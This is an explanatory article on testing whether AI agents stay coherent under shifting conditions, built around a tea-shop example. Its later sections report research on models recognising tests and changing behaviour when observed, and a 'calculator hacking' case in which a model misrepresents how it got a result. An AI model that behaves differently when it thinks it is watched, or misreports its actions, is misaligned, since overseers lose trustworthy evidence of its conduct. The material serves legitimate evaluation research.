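# Measuring whether AI systems stay coherent under shifting conditions without continuous external correction

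## The question and the parts of a system under test

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it take a series of actions, such as editing files, placing orders or answering customers, until a task ends. Most tests of agents check whether the agent finished the task. Fewer check whether an agent left to work alone keeps behaving in an orderly way that serves its task when its circumstances change and nothing else continually corrects it.

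That question contains three conditions, and a test that drops any of them measures something else.

The circumstances have to change. An agent that fills in the same form a thousand times may show endurance, but its makers prepared it for that form. The harder cases involve a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations its makers trained or tuned it on and those it now meets. The shift may be in its tools, its users, its task or the length of its history.

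The behaviour has to stay coherent, but "coherent" can mean several things. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents with long tasks, uses "coherence" to mean coherence over time, where actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan, without silent drift, forgotten commitments or self-contradiction. The word can also mean that repeated attempts at one task come out alike, or that an agent keeps to the same rules and character across situations that differ on the surface. Each meaning needs its own test, because an agent can be coherent in one sense and not in another. For example, an agent that abandons its goal on the same day in every attempt is very consistent between attempts but not over time. An agent that holds to its goal may also reach it by a different route each time.

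The system must also stay coherent without continuous correction from outside the model. Such correction can come from people or from the software around the model, but a plain error message doesn't count, because it only gives information about a result. Hardly any agent works with no human contact at all. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes human oversight in its definition of an agentic system, but "at a frequency substantially lower than the action frequency". Whether a system stays coherent on its own is still an open question if its owner looks in once a week, but when a checker inspects every action and sends back the bad ones, the coherence is largely due to the checker.

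### Why the question has grown in importance

A false statement from a chatbot usually reaches a reader who can check it. Syed and colleagues point out that an agent can turn the same mistake into an action, and can repeat or compound it before anyone notices. Suppose an agent takes 1,200 steps in a month, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake. The chance of a month without any mistakes is $0.999^{1200}$, or about 30%. Real mistakes are hardly independent, since one wrong entry in an agent's notes can spoil many later steps. But at least one mistake is normal over that many steps, so it matters a great deal whether the agent notices and repairs it.

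People now leave agents alone for that long. In Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), William Hu describes an agent that is idle most of the time, starts when an event or a timer triggers it, works for a while, saves what it will need later and goes idle again. It repeats this indefinitely without direct supervision. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* lists several such products from the autumn of 2026, including Microsoft's Autopilot, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*, Duet is for professionals and small business owners. It keeps working after the user closes the app, but asks permission before it sends messages, makes payments or deletes anything.

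The work has also grown harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the unaided success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of its human researchers' work. At that ratio, people can hardly read every step the agents take.

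This growth is often measured by the time horizon, but estimates of it can be very uncertain. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it keeps up to date, the testing organisation METR defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured in human experts' working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, such as 50%. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of its successor, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The 95% interval around the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to tell such models apart. Measurement was still a problem in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the capabilities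 relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent worked or went unsupervised. Running a business for a month consists mostly of jobs that would take a person a few minutes each, with long waits in between. A model with a twelve-hour horizon could still lose track of what it was doing in the third week, and we couldn't predict that from the horizon alone.

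### One step of an agent's loop

In an invented case, an agent runs a small online tea shop for thirty days. The owner gives it £1,000 and tells it to keep the shop in stock, treat customers fairly and end the month with more money than it started with. It orders tea from a supplier whose computer system accepts orders as a set of named fields, one of them called "quantity". On day ten the supplier renames that field "units" without telling anyone, and orders that use the old name start returning an error.

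The case is plausible. In *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, Prakash (2026) works through the design of a similar agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. The agent has to cope with a supplier who may raise the price after the order, ask a question or not answer.

On the morning of day ten, the shop's stock record shows four tins of green tea. The record is part of the *environment*, which is everything the agent acts on: the stock database, the supplier's system, the customers and the bank account. The *harness*, the software around the model, which some researchers call the scaffold, reads the record and combines it with the owner's instructions, a description of the available tools and the recent history into a text called the *context*. The *model*, a trained network, takes in the context and produces more text, perhaps some reasoning and then a request to use the ordering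 tool with "quantity" set to 40. The request doesn't change the environment until the harness has checked it against the permissions and budget and sent it to the supplier. The supplier's system rejects it. The harness then adds the error message to the history and builds a new context, and the loop begins again.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write the same step in symbols:

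$$e_t \to x_t \to o_t \to c_t \to y_t \to a_t \to e_{t+1}$$

The environment, in state $e_t$, produces a raw signal $x_t$, which the harness converts into an observation $o_t$. The harness then builds the context $c_t$ from the goal, the observations so far and its stored memory. The model samples an output $y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t)$, the harness turns that output into an executed action $a_t$, and the environment moves to its next state, $e_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t)$. The model acts at only one point in this chain, and its only input is $c_t$. Its output $y_t$ is a proposal, distinct from the action $a_t$, and may lead to several actions or to none. Because the model's output and the environment's next state both involve chance, two attempts from the same starting point can diverge within a few steps.

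The model has only its training and its context to work from. If the harness shortens the supplier's message to "order failed", the model never receives the reason. Information can also be lost when the context grows too long. Thirty days of orders and customer emails may be more text than a model can take in at once, and a common remedy is *compaction*, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that the work can continue. Anthropic's developer document *Compaction* describes a version that starts by default at 150,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). The model writes the summary, under an instruction to record the state of the task, the next steps and anything it has learned, and the software then drops the older messages. If the shop's agent learns the new field name on day ten and a compaction on day fourteen leaves it out, the model will meet the renamed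 field as if for the first time. Both the software, which set the timing and the instruction, and the model, which wrote the summary, contribute to that failure.

How much belongs to the harness is partly a matter of definition. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires four things of it:

- a loop of reasoning, action and observation
- an interface to tools
- active management of the context
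- at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience

Harnesses often also include memory, a checker that verifies finished work, and rules for retrying failed calls. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses three procedures: one builds the context, one executes actions and updates the state, and one decides when to stop. It too assigns retry and stopping rules to the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds decisions about where to store state and how to recover from failures.

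The word "agent" is also used inconsistently. Chen and colleagues use it for the model and its prompting method, excluding the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. This wider sense fits better with what testers can observe, because the model and harness act only together. The *evaluation harness* is separate software that sets up tests and collects results. De Macedo distinguishes it from the agent's harness by timing, since the agent's harness intervenes during the work and the evaluation harness evaluates the work afterwards.

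A *run* is one attempt at a task from start to finish, so the shop's whole month is one run. It is also called a "trial" or "episode". Hu's guide to always-on agents instead uses "run" for a single waking stretch, of which the shop's month might contain hundreds. The *scorer* is the procedure that turns what the agent did into a result. It can read the record of the run or the state in which the run left the environment, and the two may differ. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the result depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, the shop's agent might note "forty tins ordered" on day ten while the supplier has no such order.

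Scorers also make mistakes. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had anticipated.

### Three explanations of one good balance

Say the shop finishes day thirty with £1,600, and the scorer reads only the bank balance. The agent passes.

One explanation is that the model read the error message, asked the supplier's system for its current list of fields, resent the order with "units" in place of "quantity", and wrote the new name in its notes so that day eleven went smoothly. Most people would imagine this if they heard that the agent had stayed coherent through a change.

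But the harness may have produced the recovery. Resending the same faulty order would achieve nothing, but a harness might fetch the supplier's current order form after any rejection and show it to the model with the message "the order failed, use this form". It might also remind the model every morning to compare stock with open orders, so that a model which had given up on green tea on day ten returned to it on day eleven. Some of this help leaves hardly any trace in the model's behaviour. In the durable execution that Prakash describes, the software records the result of each step that touches the outside world. After a crash, it reruns the program, skips the finished steps and rebuilds the state from the record, so the model need not detect or repair anything.

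The shop may also have been lucky. The agent might have placed a large order on day nine and had enough tea for the rest of the month. Customers might have wanted little green tea in those weeks, or the supplier might have restored the old field name on day twelve after other shops complained. In any of these cases, the change didn't really test the agent, so the £1,600 is no evidence of whether it would cope with the next one.

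A poor balance is just as ambiguous, because the model may have failed to understand the error, or the harness may have cut off the half of the message that explained it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a failure can come from a weak model or from a harness that handles observations and recovery badly, and that a high score can come partly from workflows the harness's developers built for that task. Chen and colleagues count how to divide credit between model and harness among the field's most consequential open measurement problems.

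None of this matters to the owner of the shop as long as the supplier's changes stay within what the harness can handle, because she bought the whole agent and it made money. Asking how a model would do "alone" is also somewhat artificial, since no model acts without some harness. But the question starts to matter if she moves the same model to different software, or if the supplier does something that nobody wrote a rule for. What she can expect then depends on which explanation of the first month was true. To find out, she would need the record of day ten, several more runs, and at least one run with the retries and reminders switched off.

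## Shifting conditions and how tests create them

To test an agent under changed conditions, testers have to decide what to change, and then show that the change was really new to the model. Statistics supplies a vocabulary for the kinds of change. Let $x$ be what the agent receives, such as a customer's email together with the shop's records, and let $y$ be the right response, such as a refund or a replacement. The two occur together with some joint probability, which we can factor in two ways:

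$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Formally, a distribution shift is a difference in this joint probability between training and use. Its main types differ in which factor moves.

*Covariate shift* changes $P(x)$ but not $P(y \mid x)$. For example, if the tea shop's customers start writing from their phones, their messages will have more typos and fewer full sentences, but a customer whose tin arrived crushed should still get a replacement.

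*Label shift* changes $P(y)$, how often each response is the right one, while $P(x \mid y)$ stays fixed. Suppose customers write "where is my tea?" in the same words whether their parcel is late or lost. In an ordinary month, one in ten of these parcels is lost, but after a flood at the courier's depot, half are. An agent that always promises the tea will turn up was right nine times in ten before the flood and is right half the time after it, though no single email looks unusual.

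*Concept shift* changes $P(y \mid x)$, so that the same input calls for a different response. With the supplier's renamed field, for example, an order that uses "quantity" is wrong on day ten even if the agent's context is identical to day nine's. No model could detect the change before the first rejection, so it would be unfair to count the first order as a failure. A test of concept shift has to score what the agent does after evidence of the change arrives.

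Researchers also speak of *semantic shift*, where the right responses in use don't overlap at all with those in training. If the agent's makers had prepared it only for orders and complaints, a letter from a tax inspector would come close. Real events usually mix different types of shift. The flood, for example, changes how often parcels are lost and probably also how angrily people write.

### Effective robustness and the older image tests

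People who built image classifiers had an advantage here, because they knew which pictures their models had trained on. For ImageNet-C, released in 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich took a standard set of test photographs and applied fifteen kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog, each at five strengths. This is covariate shift, because the damage changes the image but not its correct label. WILDS, a 2021 collection of ten datasets, used changes that occur in practice. In one, a model learns to find tumours on tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another.

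Accuracy usually fell after such shifts, but better models tended to score higher both before and after. A high score on damaged photographs might therefore mean only that the model was good at photographs. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed *effective robustness* to separate the two:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a curve fitted to many ordinary models, and it predicts a model's accuracy after the shift from its accuracy before. If models with 80% accuracy on the original pictures typically get 60% on the shifted ones, a new model with 80% and 66% has an effective robustness of six percentage points. A model with 90% and 72% has a higher shifted score, but its effective robustness is zero if the curve predicts 72%. Taori and colleagues applied this measure to 204 models and found that most techniques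 for making models robust barely helped on natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data helped more. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored far above the curve.

That success also made the method harder to use. The curve requires a group of ordinary models that share a known training set, and a gap above it is easy to interpret only if the shifted pictures are unfamiliar. Neither condition holds well for a model that has learned from much of the web. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed list of familiar categories no longer works for models that handle both images and text. Their replacement contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about common objects that sit oddly in a scene or have an unusual form. They used other models to score how well each picture matched a caption, then had people check the weak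 matches. Ten current models did notably worse on these objects. But an object can match its caption weakly because it is small or half hidden, which would make even a familiar object hard to identify.

### Substitutes for knowing the training data

With text, too, testers often can't tell whether a test question is new to the model. Most makers of language models don't publish their training data, and *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the data is so vast that test questions may have leaked into it. Testers therefore estimate unfamiliarity indirectly.

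One estimate is *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a model finds a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(u) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model's token predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A model that has learned its training data well should assign low probability to text unlike that data.

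Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, checked this with OLMo, a family of models whose training text, Dolma, is public. OLMo's perplexity on a statement correlated strongly with how often the statement's word sequences occurred in Dolma. They made statements less familiar with typing errors, translation and an inverted word order like Yoda's in *Star Wars*. For each version, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activity. They scored the probes by AUC (also AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On simple statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or above and got worse as perplexity rose. They got worse even on questions that the model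 answered correctly in the ordinary test.

But perplexity mostly measures wording. A notice from the supplier that orders must now use the field "units" would have low perplexity because it is ordinary English, though it matters a great deal to the agent. A badly misspelt complaint would have high perplexity but might pose no new problem. To calculate perplexity, testers also need the model's token probabilities, which the makers of closed models often withhold.

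Questions about events after a model's training ended are more certain to be new to it. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared news questions from 2023, within their models' training period, with questions from August to December 2025, after it. The models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning got almost nothing right in either period, and refused to answer 73.55% of the 2023 questions and 77.39% of the 2025 ones. If they had been distinguishing what they could know from what they couldn't, they should have refused far fewer of the 2023 questions. The similar rates show that they were refusing more or less regardless of whether the events fell within their training period.

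Asking about events after a model's training cutoff guarantees that the answer is new to the model, but it doesn't guarantee a new kind of situation. A question about this year's election has the same form as one about the last election, and an agent with web search can look up the answer. The test also stops working when developers train the next model on later data.

Testers can produce thousands of rewordings and already know the right answer to each. Rewording can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request. But a rewording that keeps the meaning creates only covariate shift, so an agent could pass every such test and still keep sending "quantity" to the supplier for a week. Some rewordings also change the meaning. Haller and colleagues included negation among their transformations, which turns a true statement into a false one, so the correct label must change too. Machine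 translation can introduce mistakes that the tester then counts against the model.

### Changes in an agent's tools, instructions and history

For an agent, $x$ is the whole context, so its tool results, standing instructions and record of past actions can all shift while the customers and the tea stay the same.

A tester can change tools directly by renaming a field, rearranging the results or removing a tool. Fault injection, which makes a tool fail or return wrong data, mainly tests self-correction. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour, so they try to reproduce the original outages when they simulate an agent's work.

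Standing instructions can go out of date while an agent is still using them. The shop's agent may have written "orders take a quantity" in its notes on day two, and the harness will keep adding that line to the context after day ten. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift*, studied this problem in a simulated telecom help desk. They held the model, tools and harness fixed and let only the standing instruction change over ten batches of work. The mix of tasks alternated between batches, so advice that suited one phase could be out of date in the next and useful again later. After each batch, a separate process diagnosed what had gone wrong and revised the instruction.

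The agent's score was the share of tasks it completed successfully in all three attempts. With the original instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.1%. When the process kept the instruction as plain text and added to it step by step, the agent scored 19.1% after the last batch. It scored 66.1% when the process kept the instruction as a graph of linked rules and checked each edit against nearby rules for contradictions and duplicates. The model was the same throughout, and the plain-text instruction was 1.6 times as long as the graph-based one, so most of the difference came from how the process maintained the instruction. However, the test covered only one model in one domain, and the two methods used different numbers of model calls. The process that revised the instruction was also outside the agent, so the 66.1% doesn't measure how the agent would perform alone.

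An agent's conditions can shift as its history grows, even if nothing outside it changes. After a month, an agent that places orders has weeks of emails, prices and old plans in its context when it chooses the next one. To measure the effect of length, a tester can give the agent the same day's work twice, once with a short history and once with a long one, and keep the relevant facts identical.

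The agent's own actions also produce situations that nobody planned. If it orders 400 tins instead of 40, it has to run a shop with a full storeroom and an empty bank account, which may be unlike anything in its training. The section's earlier notation hides this, because it treats $P(x)$ as fixed by the world, whereas an agent's later inputs depend on its earlier outputs. Take the agent from before, with 1,200 steps and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake at each. If every mistake stays separate, we expect 1.2 bad steps. Now assume the worst case, in which the first mistake puts the agent in unfamiliar territory and it never recovers. The expected number of bad steps is then

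$$\sum_{t=1}^{1200}\left[1-(1-0.001)^t\right] \approx 500$$

Real agents should fall somewhere between the two, depending on how well they handle problems they caused earlier. A test that starts every task from a clean state can't measure this.

Williams and colleagues have some related evidence on how much it matters which model wrote the earlier replies in a conversation. They had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in conversations from when it was in use and in conversations from when GPT-5.2 was in use. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the rates in the two sets differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. The sets also differed in their users and dates. GPT-5.4 wrote only one reply in each chat, so the effect could be larger after an agent has taken hundreds of its own actions.

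### Paired tests and curves

If an agent succeeds in 82% of ordinary tasks and 73% of tasks with changed tools, the second set may just have been harder. The usual remedy is a *paired test*, which runs the same task with and without the shift. In the tea shop example, both runs would have the same customers, prices and starting money, but the supplier would rename the field in only one.

Pairing also makes the statistics more precise. For example, the agent might pass 70 of 100 tasks under both conditions, fail 15 under both, pass 12 only without the shift, and pass 3 only with it. Its success rate would fall from 82% to 73%, but only the 15 tasks whose result changed would be evidence of the shift's effect. McNemar's test is used to check whether those 15 split more unevenly than chance would explain. If either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur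 about 3.5% of the time.

Results can also differ by chance under the same conditions, so a good design includes pairs with no shift. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran identical harmless prompts under different condition labels and found that compliance rates differed by 0.0014 on average and 0.0083 at most. Their main measure is the absolute difference $|S_{c_1} - S_{c_2}|$ in a safety score between two matched conditions. The absolute value discards the direction of the change, so they also report the signed difference. Month-long agent runs need more repetition than single prompts.

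A pair measures the effect of only one size of shift. With several sizes, such as the five strengths of damage in ImageNet-C, a tester can draw a curve. Haller and colleagues plotted the probe's AUC against average perplexity, fitted a line, and used its slope to measure robustness. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was −1.76 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and −0.43 on the simple true-or-false statements, so the knowledge behind the exam questions was more sensitive to presentation.

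Slopes can be misleading, since a model that guesses from the start has a perfectly flat line. Fitting a straight line can also hide a sudden collapse at one strength of shift. Many changes that matter to agents have no natural unit for the horizontal axis. Renaming five fields isn't obviously five times as large a shift as renaming one, particularly if the supplier's error message explains all five.

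### The move from test to real use

Even after a perfect test in an artificial shop, a system faces one more shift when it moves to a real one. The tasks come in different proportions, the tools behave differently, and real customers' messages don't read like test questions. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) defines the evaluation differential as the divergence in a model's behaviour when it gets the same task under conditions it recognises as a test and under conditions continuous with real use.

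Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured the whole gap between testing and real use by forecasting how often a new model would misbehave, then checking the forecasts after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, replaced the last reply with one from the new model, and counted misbehaviour. After release they counted again in real traffic. The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Where a rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the categories where a comparison was possible, it got 92% right, against 54% for a conventional test built from prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, partly because many rates hardly changed.

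They also split the error into its sources. Write $r(A \to B)$ for the rate of misbehaviour when model $A$ continues conversations from the use of model $B$, and $r(A)$ for the real rate after $A$'s release. The ratio of forecast to reality for GPT-5.4 is then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right side of the equation is the effect of using old conversations, and the second is the effect of the simulated environment. The environment caused the largest errors. In "calculator hacking", for example, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Small differences in the software around a model can therefore matter more than a change in what people ask it.

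The environment is even harder to copy for agents, whose work can involve hundreds of tool calls. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Without aids, the model's imitations passed as the real session in only 11.6% of comparisons by a judge model. This rose to 49.5% when the imitating model had the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network access. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the two apart. The method still depends on records of past use, which won't include an entirely new tool.

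### Whether models recognise tests

The change from tests to real use has received particular attention because a model may be able to recognise when it is being tested. "Recognise" here means only that the model's answers or internal activity distinguish tests from real use. Most measurements involve asking the model whether it is being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. Each model read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered closed questions about each one, such as whether the exchange served a practical task or an assessment. A transcript's score was the fraction of questions that the model answered with "test". The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and in each closed model family the newest release scored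 highest. Later models will probably distinguish tests from real use at least as well.

The same experiments exposed two weaknesses in how researchers had measured whether models recognize tests. First, earlier work put one fixed set of questions to every model, which understated recognition by up to 0.08 for some of them. Second, some of the apparent recognition of tests was recognition of a writing style. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and among conversations from real use, every model scored those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. The wording of the question also affected the answers. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never gave the "test" answer when asked about the motive behind the exchange, but gave it more than 89% of the time when asked about the exchange's origin.

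Conventional tests are often easy to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The rate for conversations from the researchers' simulation was much closer to the rate for real ones.

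Researchers still dispute how far such results reflect only format. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 500 chat transcripts, and 24 of the models beat chance at telling tests from real requests. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714. They then used prompts in which format and purpose varied independently, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, about the level of guessing, because it had been recognising exam questions, whatever their purpose. Nobody has shown that the larger closed models would lose as much under the same control. Format still matters to test designers, because a model that behaves differently whenever it meets an exam format will give misleading results in an exam.

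Asking a model whether it is being tested also shows only what it can tell when prompted. To find out whether it distinguishes tests from real use unprompted, researchers look for remarks about testing in its reasoning. These are usually rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), they stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. They are much more common in tests designed to provoke misconduct, where Williams and colleagues found them in 1.2% to 26.8% of GPT-5.2's runs, compared with 0.018% of real traffic. The rates also depend on the scoring rules. The grader in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts even a tentative suspicion of being tested, while other graders are instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt.

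Developers now routinely compare a model's behaviour in tests and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that its model remarked on testing about as often in safety tests as in real traffic, except in a test of attempts to break its safeguards. The report adds that a model's silence isn't evidence that it failed to recognise a test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) gives a good reason for that caution. In all six open models studied, a simple probe of the model's internal activations could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of this distinction, and the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention testing (the correlation stayed below 0.19). But the test prompts came from a benchmark and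 the real ones from chat logs, so the probe may also have picked up differences in format.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves. To find out whether it does, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in names and web addresses, which were plausible in one version and obviously fake in the other. In three open reasoning models, they found a direction in the internal activity that went with remarks about being tested, and edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken it. In QwQ-32B, strengthening it raised the share of answers with such remarks from 17.7% to 57.9%, and weakening it lowered the share to 0.81%.

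Strengthening the signal made models more willing to carry out harmful tasks that were plainly hypothetical, perhaps because nothing real was at stake. On tasks with realistic details, the effect varied by model, and weakening the signal doubled the rate at which Qwen3-32B carried out harmful ones. So a model that recognises a test can look safer or less safe than it is.

A similar edit worked in a case where the right answer was known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to add certain notes to its code in tests but not in real use. Pushing the model's internal activity towards "real use" made it add the notes less often.

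A simpler method is to tell the model that it is being tested. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages, each with and without an added note. When the note called the conversation a formal safety evaluation, refusals of harmful requests rose by 13.8 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9. A note that the company logged responses to improve its service raised harmful refusals by only 2.5 points. Adding that a safety team would review the logs brought the rise to 7.1 points, so the models were responding to more than being observed. But the safety team's note also mentioned usage policies, so it may have worked partly as a reminder of the rules.

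Nayan and colleagues' results make that explanation more plausible. They put 200 harmful requests to 35 models. The models complied 18.0% of the time with no added framing, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If the models had been more cautious because they believed they were being tested, telling them the situation was real should hardly have had the same effect. Any sentence that raises the stakes may make these models more careful. Across all the experiments, recognition, behaviour and internal signals were only weakly related, so a high recognition score doesn't by itself show that a test result is wrong.

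A test result can become unusable if the model often remarks that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment for this reason.

These experiments on behaviour all scored single answers to mostly harmful requests, a very different task from ordering tea for a shop over a month. A longer run gives a model more chances to detect that its surroundings are artificial. For example, simulated customers may never lose patience, and the supplier may reply within seconds at three in the morning. If the agent began to treat the shop as a simulation, its behaviour could change in the second week, and the record might look just like drift. Testers could check for this by rerunning the same month with slower suppliers and real customers' emails, then comparing when the behaviour changes.

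## Coherence as consistency between repeated runs

The simplest meaning of coherence is that a system does the same thing when it gets the same task again. To measure this, a tester resets the environment, repeats the run several times and compares the results. For the tea shop, every run covers the same month, with the same starting £1,000, the same customers and the same field renamed on day ten.

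Two runs can have the same outcome but differ in nearly everything else. The agent might have green tea in stock at the end of both months, but in one of them only after forty failed orders. Most measures compare only outcomes, because pass or fail is easy to count.

### Success in every run

The best-known measure is pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it for a test in which an agent handles a simulated customer's requests under the rules of an airline or a shop. Programming tests already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. That suits code, since a programmer can test eight attempts and keep one that works. Pass^k suits customer service better, because an agent can't issue a refund several times and then choose the best attempt.

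If an agent succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^{\,k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of $0.9^8$, or 43%. Another agent might succeed every time on half the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is $(1+0.8^8)/2$, or 58%. A third agent might always succeed on 90% of the tasks and always fail on the rest, which makes both its average and its pass^8 90%. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when the failures are spread evenly over the tasks. The third agent's owner is in the best position, because she can find out which tasks it fails and give them to a person.

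Testers have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of runs. With $c$ successes in $n$ runs, *τ-bench* estimates a task's pass^k as the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose the tester runs the shop's month five times and the agent handles the renamed field in four. The estimate of pass^3 is then 4/10, or 40%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. Hsu and Lu's scores for the telecom help desk were pass^3 scores, because a task counted only if the agent completed it in all three attempts.

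Pass^k mixes consistency with ability. An agent that fails every time has a pass^k of zero, even though its results are perfectly consistent. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, tries to separate the two by dividing pass^3 by the average success rate, but the resulting score still depends on ability. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.81 and one that succeeds 10% of the time scores 0.01, although both produce their more common result 90% of the time.

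The number may also reflect variation in the simulated customer, not only in the agent. A second model plays the customer in *τ-bench*, and its messages vary from run to run even though its instructions stay the same. Some failures may occur because the agent handles one phrasing well and another badly, which is closer to the covariate shift of the previous section than to pure chance.

### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

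A pass rate doesn't show whether the failures resemble one another. An agent that always orders forty tins too many has a different problem from one that orders forty too many in some months and forty too few in others. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used an old statistical formula to separate the two. If $a$ is the system's answer, which varies between runs, and $y$ is the true value, then

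$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(a-y)^2]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[a]-y)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\mathbb{E}[a])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias is how far the average answer lies from the truth, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the variance divided by the error, with both summed over all the questions in a test. Suppose the true value is 0:

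| Answers in repeated runs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 and −2, equally often | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
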